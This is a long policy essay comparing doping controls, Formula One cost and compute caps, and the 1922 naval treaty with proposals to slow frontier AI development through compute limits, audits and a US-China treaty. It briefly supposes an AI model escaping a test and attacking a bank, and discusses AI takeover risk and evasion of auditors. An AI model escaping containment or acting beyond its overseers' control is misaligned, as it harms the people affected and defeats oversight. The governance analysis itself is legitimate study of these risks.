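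A law Trump signed on 3 February 2026 sets aside $3.7 million for WADA but releases it only after an outside audit (San Mateo Daily Journal, *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*). Steptoe calls this a permanent end to the payments, which seems too strong if an audit would release them. WADA rejected the audit demand and said it was still financially sound. Its president, Witold Banka, said he expected the Americans to pay soon (Grohmann 2026, *Olympics-WADA chief confident US will pay up and return to executive committee*). In March, WADA put off its own discussion of withheld funds (Swimming World 2026, *World Anti-Doping Agency Tables Funds Withholding Discussion, Area of Conflict with U.S*).

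Anti-doping enforcement was weakest where a government controlled the evidence, and a government that disliked the result could punish the inspectors by withholding its funding. Washington may have been right about the swimmers, but a government with a weaker case could do the same. Even so, the Olympic organisers could exclude the Russian team, because they decide who enters and could still hold the Games without it.

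### A contest that nobody can be barred from

Nobody can keep the United States or China out of AI development, because both have capable companies, enormous electricity supplies and domestic customers. If an international body declared that one of them had broken a limit, the offender would keep its models and go on improving them. It could also veto any United Nations Security Council resolution against it.

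Leaving also has different consequences in sport and in AI. When the United States and some sixty other countries stayed away from the 1980 Moscow Olympics, their athletes won no medals and the Soviet Union won more than it otherwise would have. A country that withdrew from an AI limit would get ahead of the countries that stayed.

### The incident channel

So far the two governments have agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, both set up during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese version of the announcement still says "AI", according to *U.S.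 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail on 10 November, before another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides planned to share methods for testing models and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. Bessent also expected them to keep competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development.

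A channel of this kind could still prevent a disaster. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and attacked an American bank, Beijing could quickly say that nobody had ordered the attack. But the government with the faulty model has to be willing to admit the fault, and the arrangements are vague. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

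A cap would need much more preparation. In July, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the US-China talks to begin with basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The Center for American Progress had hoped the September meeting would start to create time for safety research to catch up.

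### Chinese caution and American suspicion

Chinese officials often sound more worried about AI than the American president does. In Washington, Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). In November, China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could endanger human survival.

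Such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in recommending caution to the leader. China's domestic rules are better evidence that it is prepared to restrain its own companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes them as the most extensive in the world, with compulsory registration and testing of models, and says that they have not dramatically slowed innovation. A cap has to slow development to succeed, so that last point counts against reading the rules as a step towards one.

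Americans have their own reasons for distrust. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

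### Could the United States slow down alone?

The disagreement over distillation affects whether a slowdown needs China's cooperation. In *America First*, mtslive raises the possibility that the United States could set the pace alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. If Chinese developers mostly copy American models, they will slow down when the Americans do.

How long an American lead would last in a pause depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies are six months ahead and stop improving their models. If Chinese companies copy nothing, they catch up in six months. If half their progress comes from copying and disappears when the Americans stop, they take a year. If the share is three quarters, they take two years, and if it is nine tenths, they take five. A six-month lead would therefore allow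 the extra year or two that Amodei wants only if at least half of Chinese progress depended on American models. If the Americans slowed down instead of stopping, the lead would last somewhat longer.

Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he doesn't want to offer chips in exchange. In his November essay, he welcomed the incident channel and asked the United States to pursue agreement on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls help preserve the lead that American companies would use up by slowing down. But a limit accepted under those conditions could leave China permanently behind, so its government may prefer to wait until it has more chips of its own.

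Lifland thinks Amodei's essay relies too much on what the United States can do by itself. He expects the necessary slowdown to last longer than the American lead, so he thinks a deal with China is probably unavoidable. He would end his proposed pause without a deal only if negotiations failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless. The United States would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down by other means.

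If researchers can make very capable AI safe in a year, the lead over China may give them enough time without a treaty, though one would still help. If the work takes ten years, China would take the lead even if it were friendly and continued at only half speed.

### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose one of the deals that Lifland would like to negotiate. The institute expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft agreement would stop AI from becoming generally more capable, for decades if necessary, but let people keep using existing AI.

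Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly. They limit compute instead because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They count the arithmetic operations in a training run, known as floating-point operations or FLOP:

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
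| Other training above 10²² FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum for a new model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that maximum.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. It would be hard for a hobbyist to cross the upper threshold by accident, or for a cheat with one small cluster to cross it quickly.

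Each government would have 120 days to find the larger clusters on its territory, gather them in declared facilities and send in a list. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would watch the declared facilities continuously, using cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. The treaty would also require tracking new chips from the factory, which the concentrated supply chain makes easier.

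AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside a company's staff could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That seems plausible at sites the inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find an undeclared data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they aren't sure about one with 1,000, and they say clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 is therefore below the size they expect can be found reliably, and they also rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum.

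A compute limit also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer would need only a twenty-seventh as much, and the same 10²⁴ FLOP could train a far more capable model. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods and chips, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

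The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council in which each had a veto, whereas a racing team has no veto over the FIA's weighing of its car. If one country suspected a secret site in another, the council could order a special inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these a year. But the council would have to agree unanimously, so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model this procedure, is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it, and the two countries concerned have no vote.

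A country that could not get the inspection it wanted would fall back on its own intelligence services and, in the end, on force. Under the draft treaty, the accused government must first answer questions within five days. It could then face trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Other members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. These measures would also apply to countries outside the treaty and to any member that left. Such a threat might deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine either nuclear superpower bombing the other's data centres over a disputed training run, and each would know the other was reluctant.

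The draft is also becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues assumed that running existing models did little to advance AI research, so monitoring could concentrate on training. They warned that once AI could substantially automate that research, a treaty would also have to control how people used finished models, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The incident channel resembles the first steps they suggest towards it, which include AI hotlines between the two governments.

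### Battleships by the ton

Rival states have accepted a cap on their most powerful technology before. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed to end an expensive competition in battleships. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these totals for each fleet:

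| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

"Capital ships" were in practice battleships and battlecruisers. The three largest navies had a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could weigh more than 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years. The treaty listed the ships each country could keep. Countries had to make most of the others unfit for combat within six months and scrap them within eighteen. The treaty also barred members from building oversized warships for anyone else.

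The treaty created no inspectorate. Each government had to tell the others when it began and finished a replacement ship, and to report the ship's weight, length, width and depth in the water. The other governments could check the weight against the dimensions, because a floating ship weighs as much as the water it displaces. An imaginary battleship 700 feet long, 100 feet wide and 30 feet deep in the water displaces 1.26 million cubic feet of seawater if its hull fills 60% of a box that size. Thirty-five cubic feet of seawater weigh a ton, so the ship weighs about 36,000 tons, slightly over the limit. Lying about the depth by a foot would hide only about 1,200 tons. The treaty also fixed the conditions of measurement, as the FIA had to do for Mercedes' engine. A ship's official weight included its crew, ammunition and stores, but not its fuel.

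Governments cheated on the treaty anyway. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) accuses Japan of cheating extensively, but considers the treaty a success because it stopped the arms race in battleships and cut spending. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to put into Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that she was well over her legal weight. Such cheating improved individual ships, but nobody could hide an extra fleet of battleships.

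The rivalry moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have, and cruisers close to that maximum soon became standard in all five navies. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a total, but the London treaty of 1930 set one for the three largest navies. It also extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

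The treaty set a separate limit on carriers, but it left plenty of room for growth. Each country could convert into carriers two large hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan's two, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, where aircraft sank or damaged American battleships, a type of ship the treaty had also limited. A limit on pretraining might likewise push AI developers towards reinforcement learning and methods that nobody has thought to limit.

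Any member could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, though it had to last until at least the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, and hid the work so well that American intelligence underestimated the size of the guns for most of the war.

### What AI has in common with battleships

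The Washington treaty restrained rival states for fourteen years without a governing body above them, so it worked without two of the conditions that sport relies on. It roughly met the other two. Battleships were easy to count, and their value was mostly positional, since a navy with half as many was no worse off if its rivals also had half as many. The treaty saved taxpayers money without depriving anyone of a medicine, whereas a cap on AI might leave some people without one.

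Large data centres, like shipyards, are few, expensive and hard to hide. But an observer who counted a shipyard's battleships knew most of what mattered, whereas a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. An AI treaty would also have to deal with two problems that battleships did not pose. A rival can train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, and somebody can copy a model's weights onto a disk.

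Japan's acceptance of 60% is the most useful precedent for Amodei's combination of export controls and agreement. Naval Gazing points out that Japan got far more tonnage than its economy could have supported in an unlimited race. The Americans knew how far they could push because they were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. The bargain included a promise not to build new fortifications on many Pacific islands, which made a smaller fleet safer for Japan. Even so, resentment of the ratio helped turn Japan's navy against the treaty. China might accept second place in AI on similar terms if it expected to fall further behind without a limit, but it has less reason to do so if it expects to catch up.

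A country could also break out of an AI treaty much faster than a naval one. Japan's notice gave the other navies two years' warning, and the *Yamato* then took four more years to build. A country that left an AI treaty could switch its chips from serving customers to training within days. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice, during which the departing country must give up its large clusters or disable them under supervision. A government leaving in order to race would have little reason to comply.

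## Could a Formula One style cost cap work on AI research?

Whoever enforces a limit on AI research has to work from the company's own records, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. Formula One has had the same problem since its cost cap began in 2021. The FIA can't tell what a car cost by watching it race, so it relies on accounts, signed declarations and auditors.

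### What a racing team may spend

The basic limit was $145 million in 2021, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million a season from 2023 to 2025, before adjustments for inflation. It rose to $215 million in 2026. Barretto (2026), in *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?*, calls the rise roughly neutral because teams must now count several costs they used to leave out. These include the yearly depreciation of their equipment, which used to fall under a separate limit on capital spending. Teams must also generally count all the pay of people who divide their time between Formula One and other projects, where they used to count only part of it.

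The cap applies to the cost of designing, making, testing and racing the car. The FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) exclude marketing, pay for the drivers and the three other highest-paid people, the legal and personnel departments, and flights and hotels for races. Engines have a separate cap. A team may divide its money as it likes within the limit.

Each team sends the FIA its full accounts for the previous season by 31 March, according to Motor Sport Magazine's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?* (2023). The team principal, chief executive, finance chief and technical director must sign a declaration that the accounts are complete and accurate, and the team must keep its records, including emails, for five years. The FIA's auditors visit the factories and usually finish in late summer or early autumn, about nine months after the season ended.

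Any spending above the cap is a breach. The FIA classes an overspend of less than 2% ($4.3 million in 2026) as minor and anything larger as material, and a team with a material breach must lose championship points. The threshold used to be 5%. Red Bull's 1.6% overspend in 2021, which led to a fine and a cut in aerodynamic testing, would count as minor under either rule.

### A limit on computing

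Formula One also limits compute directly. A car's speed depends heavily on how air flows over it, which teams study with scale models in wind tunnels and with computer simulations. The FIA limits how much each team can use both in each period of about two months. Under the scale that applied from 2022 to 2025, the standard allowance was 320 wind tunnel runs, 2,000 new shapes to simulate and 6 million units of computing. One unit is one processor core running for an hour at a clock speed of one gigahertz. At three gigahertz, the allowance would be enough to run about 1,400 cores continuously for the whole period.

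Better teams got less. The FIA updated the order halfway through each season.

| Championship position | Share of standard allowance | Wind tunnel runs | New shapes | Computing units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 224 | 1,400 | 4.2 million |
| 4th | 85% | 272 | 1,700 | 5.1 million |
| 7th | 100% | 320 | 2,000 | 6.0 million |
| 10th | 115% | 368 | 2,300 | 6.9 million |

The last team could therefore do 64% more testing than the champion. Under the 2026 financial rules, a team that overspends can still have its aerodynamic testing cut, which shows how much teams value the allowance.

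A sliding scale suits a sport that wants close racing. In AI, it would help more companies reach the frontier, and a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. A sliding scale would also give officials a reason to treat companies differently. Lifland and colleagues say one advantage of a uniform compute limit is that a government cannot use it to punish a company it dislikes.

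The unit the FIA uses to measure computing is more useful to AI regulators than the scale of the computing it regulates. The unit lets officials compare teams with different computers without asking what the computers cost. It is crude, though, because it ignores how much work a core does in each cycle, so a team with a better-designed processor gets more simulation from the same allowance.

### Money, chips or shares

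A dollar limit is attractive for AI because companies already keep accounts that auditors can read. But a dollar buys more compute for some companies than for others. Google designs its own AI chips, while many of its competitors buy from Nvidia or rent from a cloud provider. The FIA addresses a similar problem by requiring a team that buys from a related company to count the higher of the price paid and the fair value toward the cap, so a car manufacturer cannot help its racing team by selling it cheap parts. An AI regulator could value in-house chips the same way, but a chip that its designer never sells or rents out has no market price.

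The price of computing also changes. If a dollar bought 40% more computing each year, a fixed limit in dollars would allow almost twice as much computing after two years. The FIA raises its cap for inflation, but an AI regulator would probably have to lower its cap and would have to guess by how much.

The largest difficulty is that AI companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so a cap on total spending would penalize a company for having more customers. The regulator could exclude the cost of serving customers, much as the FIA excludes marketing, but it would then need to know how much chip time went to customers. With that information, it could limit research chip time directly, without considering prices.

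Limiting the share of compute a company can use for capabilities research is simpler, because the limit does not depend on prices and lets the company's business grow. But it is much less equal than Formula One's cap. With a limit of 15%, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for capabilities research, while a rival with 200,000 chips could use only 30,000. Leading companies would probably like this limit more than smaller rivals would.

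Capping the share of compute that goes to research also doesn't cap the amount of research. If a company's total compute doubled every year and its research share were cut from 66% to 15%, its research compute would return to its previous level in a little over two years. To hold the amount steady, the regulator would have to halve the share every year. Formula One lowered its cap by $5 million in each of the cap's second and third seasons, but each cut was under 4%.

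### From a log of chip time to a public figure

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how a limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research could work. Companies would first publish regular, audited statements of how they divide their compute, called verified compute allocation disclosures. They would then move compute away from capabilities research.

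The first step is to log everything the company's chips do. Each entry gives the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also points to the code and data, and to any other jobs or AI agents it started. When a model answers questions, the log records which model it was, how much text it handled and whether the company will use the answers for training. The log also includes the text, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it.

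Next, the company converts its chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. The conversion ratio can change the result a good deal. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 newer chips for customers. Research takes 33% of the total if each new chip counts as two H100s, but 25% if each counts as three. A company could honestly use either ratio, since a new chip may be twice as fast at one task and three times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use. A regulator might do better to set one list for everybody, as the FIA did with cores and gigahertz.

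AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. This includes experimenting with new training methods, preparing training data, training more capable models and any internal use of AI that supports these. The company also estimates how much compute stood idle because it was broken, in reserve or not yet installed.

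The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of its non-capabilities projects, for example 30 of them, drawn in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute actually went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45% for a single disclosure but 97% over three months. Readers would still have to recognise from the company's own description that the project was capabilities research.

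Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen think that without stronger checks, companies could misreport, especially once a slowdown gives them a reason to cheat. They also want false statements to have serious consequences. Companies would first include the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later move them into financial reports or another channel with real liability. A chief executive who might be liable would probably have the figures checked internally first. The four signatures on a racing team's accounts serve the same purpose.

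### Where the compute would go

Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with a hypothetical company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

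The first two rows add up to the company's capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points released, 32 go to customers. The company could therefore sell more during the slowdown, if customers wanted more of the existing models. That should make a cap easier for a company to accept than a limit on its whole budget.

In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap, somewhat stricter than this example, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year if the cap began in January 2027. They use the term for the very rapid progress they expect from recursive self-improvement. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any detail.

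The delay may also come at the wrong time. Lifland and colleagues found that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are relatively weak. They would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models could help more with safety research.

The economist Li Gan questions whether compute for safety has to come from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can also take it from the compute used to serve customers. In the model, doing this early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research is only about one percentage point better. On these figures, Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company gives too much compute to customers and too little to safety. But Gan's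 regulator has to respect a deadline for every new capability, so the model excludes a long slowdown by assumption. The result also depends on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody knows.

### An error of 6%

Dean and Larsen think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. In their summary of the measures, they do not say what the 6% is a share of, which matters a lot for a cap of 15%.

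If the error is a share of all the company's compute, a company that appeared to be at a 15% limit on capabilities research might really be using 21%. That would exceed the limit by 40%, which is 20 times the excess that counts as material in Formula One. If the error is a share of the capabilities compute alone, the company might be using 15.9%, an excess of 6% and three times the Formula One threshold. The first reading is perhaps more natural because the disclosures are stated as shares of total compute, but the second is possible.

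A Formula One team that overspends by even a dollar has broken the rule, and the 2% only determines how severely the FIA must treat the breach. Because the 2% is not a margin of error, the comparison makes Formula One look slightly better than it should. Nobody outside the teams knows how much spending the auditors miss.

Even under the worse reading, most of the slowdown remains, because a company that went from 66% to 21% would still have cut its capabilities share by more than two thirds. Someone who wanted to be sure the true share stayed below 15% could set the limit at 9%.

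Competitors would be harder to satisfy. If one company kept to 15% and its rival secretly used 21%, the rival would have 40% more research compute for its size. Far smaller differences cause resentment in Formula One. Motor Sport Magazine reports that after Red Bull's overspend, Lewis Hamilton claimed another $300,000 could have won him the 2021 title. That was about 0.2% of the cap. An audit accurate enough to slow AI down could therefore still fail to convince each company that the others were complying.

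Lifland (2026) nevertheless argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every plan for pacing needs such audits. Even a rule that only requires companies to monitor their models does little if a company can ignore it on chips that nobody is watching. Auditors have to confirm that the chips they know about are doing what the company claims and that there are no others. A company could then prove its restraint to its rivals, as Don Awrey could have done by wearing his helmet on television.

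### The border between safety and capabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why research is hard to classify as safety or capabilities work. Researchers worried about safety helped develop it to train models to do what people want, and it then became one of the techniques that made chatbots good enough to sell. An auditor could have reasonably put the early experiments in either category.

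Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that slows progress when a regulator limits the work it covers, still works when companies relabel their projects, and would be applied the same way by reasonable experts. They do not try to predict which work will turn out to be useful. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three requirements, but they reject this because it would leave no compute for safety research and cut off outside customers, whose use of the models spreads knowledge of what AI can do. They would still rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities research, though they ignore activities that need little compute.

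The FIA made a similar choice when it decided that the cost of staff with mixed duties should usually count in full. Splitting their time might have been more accurate, but it would have meant trusting each team's account of how they spent it. The simpler rule overstates some teams' costs but leaves less to argue about.

Formula One also has rules for counting costs that teams might otherwise leave outside the cap. Teams owned by carmakers might develop an idea in another division and then use it on the racing car, so the FIA made them count the cost of any such intellectual property. Under the 2026 rules, if an activity no longer meets the conditions for being treated as outside Formula One, the team must add back what it excluded for the previous two years. A compute cap could copy this by making a company retroactively count a safety project's compute towards its capabilities allowance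 if the project led to a better training method.

That would discourage false labels, but it might also discourage good safety research, because a company could not know in advance which projects would be expensive. Ideas are also harder to trace than car parts, because a researcher who learns something from a safety experiment will remember it when she works on the next model.

Lifland and colleagues' earlier plan would instead make companies publish their safety work, so that any capabilities research hidden in it would benefit competitors as much as themselves. They acknowledge that a company that has to publish its code may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, and researchers may then learn little from the results about its best models. They would start by requiring companies to spend about 5% of their compute on safety work, small enough to do little harm if all of it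 went to capabilities research, and raise the share to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked.

### When the same compute goes further

Under a cost cap, the team that gets the most speed from each dollar has an advantage. Formula One welcomes this, because one aim of its financial rules is to limit spending while preserving the engineering challenge. A compute cap would likewise reward AI companies for getting more capability from each chip-hour, which is a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI down.

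OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss suggest that such gains can come quickly. Across the 13 models that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed for METR, loss began to fall about seven times as fast in February 2026. The three analysts would have expected progress to slow, because under the usual scaling laws each improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. A METR employee, speaking personally in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, attributed a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to better use of compute rather than more of it.

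Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output when working on a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). That is only a hypothesis, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat a sevenfold acceleration in loss as a sevenfold acceleration in AI capability.

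A cap that cuts research from 66% to 15% of a company's compute divides its research compute by 4.4. Suppose that the company's total compute doubles each year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Its research compute then becomes six times as effective each year, and it makes up the factor of 4.4 in about ten months. A company without a cap would make the same gains and stay ahead, so the cap delays each result by about ten months. This is close to the one-year delay that Dean and Larsen found with a more elaborate model. If better methods cut the compute needed to a tenth each year, the delay would shrink to about six months.

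This calculation assumes that better methods arrive at the same speed whatever the company does. They probably would not, because researchers find them by running experiments, which also need compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

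If labour stays the same and compute falls by a factor of 4.4, progress drops to about 51% of its former speed. But AI models do a growing share of the labour, and they run on the compute that the cap restricts. If labour fell by the same factor as compute, progress would drop to 23%. The true figure would lie between the two, since the human researchers would remain.

Tadepalli was responding to METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra compute lowers AI's share to less than half, which makes a limit on research compute more attractive.

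*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model with a similar assumption. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. But limiting research to a constant share of a company's compute would cut research compute once, then let it grow as fast as the company's total. By the same reasoning, progress would eventually return to its old rate, some distance behind where it would have been. A lasting slowdown would need a share that kept falling.

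Both models would overestimate the effect of a cap if AI could improve its own software with few experiments, perhaps by reasoning better about the ones it had already run. The time-horizon model assumes this can't happen, as the paper acknowledges. The most important unknown in the case for a compute cap is probably how much an automated researcher could do on a small compute budget. The companies that a cap would restrict are also the best placed to find out.

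### What builds up under a cap

Lifland warns that a limit could create a "software overhang" if it delays large training runs but leaves other research alone. Researchers would keep finding better methods, and the first run after the delay would use all of them at once. Rivals could also steal the methods before then. He therefore wants the limit to cover experiments as well as the final training run. Dean and Larsen's limit covers both.

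OpenAI's loss figures may reflect an overhang that no rule caused. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation of the break in METR's chart. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and had plenty of unused compute for scaling up.

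Gw claims only that METR should have considered this explanation, not that it is definitely right. The figures alone cannot show whether it is. Loss fell as much in nine months as it would have in more than five years at the old rate, which looks like too much for a two-year backlog to explain. But the old rate is an average that includes the two bad years. If gw is right, the chart is weaker evidence of runaway efficiency and stronger evidence that postponed progress can return quickly.

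AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that advances in AI normally lead to further advances, which on balance makes it less likely that progress would fully catch up after a pause. A company with no new model to show may attract less investment, for example, and then have less to spend when the limit ends. It also matters whether safety researchers need to study the more capable models. If they do, two years of steady progress would help them more than two idle years followed by a sudden jump, because they could examine each new model as it came instead of spending the extra time on less capable ones.

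Dean and Larsen's cap would limit the software backlog but leave a large hardware backlog. When the cap ended, their hypothetical company could take its chips back from customers and more than triple its capabilities compute almost at once. The lost revenue would discourage this somewhat, and a regulator could also raise the allowed share in steps.

Formula One has had to regulate what teams do before a limit takes effect as well as after. In 2020, the year before the cost cap began, the FIA banned aerodynamic work on the next generation of cars so that the richest teams could not develop them while spending was still unlimited. Teams also had to wait until January 2025 to start such work on their 2026 cars. The financial rules have since restricted how teams can shift spending between years. Research counts in the year when the team pays for it, and from 2027 a team may carry forward at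 most $2 million of unused allowance, or less than 1% of the cap. An AI cap that companies expected would need similar rules, because they would otherwise have a strong incentive to do their largest training runs before it began.

A compute cap takes effect immediately, but efficiency gains weaken it over time. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a waiting period for new models to do more in the long run, so they would ideally combine the two.

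## Could AI models be approved and frozen like racing engines?

A Formula One manufacturer can't race a better engine whenever it likes, even if it has money left under its cost cap. Under the sport's homologation rules, the FIA approves an engine's design, and the manufacturer must then keep racing that design. Homologation therefore keeps out engines that break the rules and slows the improvement of engines that comply. AI proposals usually aim at only one of these effects. Some would require a developer to get approval before it releases or uses a model, while others would limit how soon a new model may help build its successor.

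### The 2026 engine rules

The current rules run from 2026 to 2030 and cover the whole power unit, which combines a petrol engine with an electric motor and battery. Each manufacturer gives the FIA a technical file and a reference unit. The FIA seals the reference unit and can later compare it with the units in the cars. After that, the manufacturer may make only certain kinds of change, and each needs approval, according to PlanetF1's *Explained*.

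Any freeze has to allow repairs, and a manufacturer can take advantage of that. During the previous freeze, which began in 2022, manufacturers could still ask to change parts that kept breaking. Renault openly designed its 2022 engine for power first and left some reliability problems to fix later.

A freeze can also preserve whatever lead a manufacturer has at the start. To address this, the FIA compares the petrol engines three times a season, using measurements such as torque and engine speed, according to its *Power Ups* (2026). A manufacturer whose engine is at least 2% behind the best may make extra upgrades and spend extra money on them outside its cost cap.

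| Gap to the best engine | Extra upgrades this season | Extra upgrades next season | Extra spending per review period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2–4% | 1 | 1 | Up to $3 million |
| 4–6% | 2 | 2 | Up to $4.65 million |
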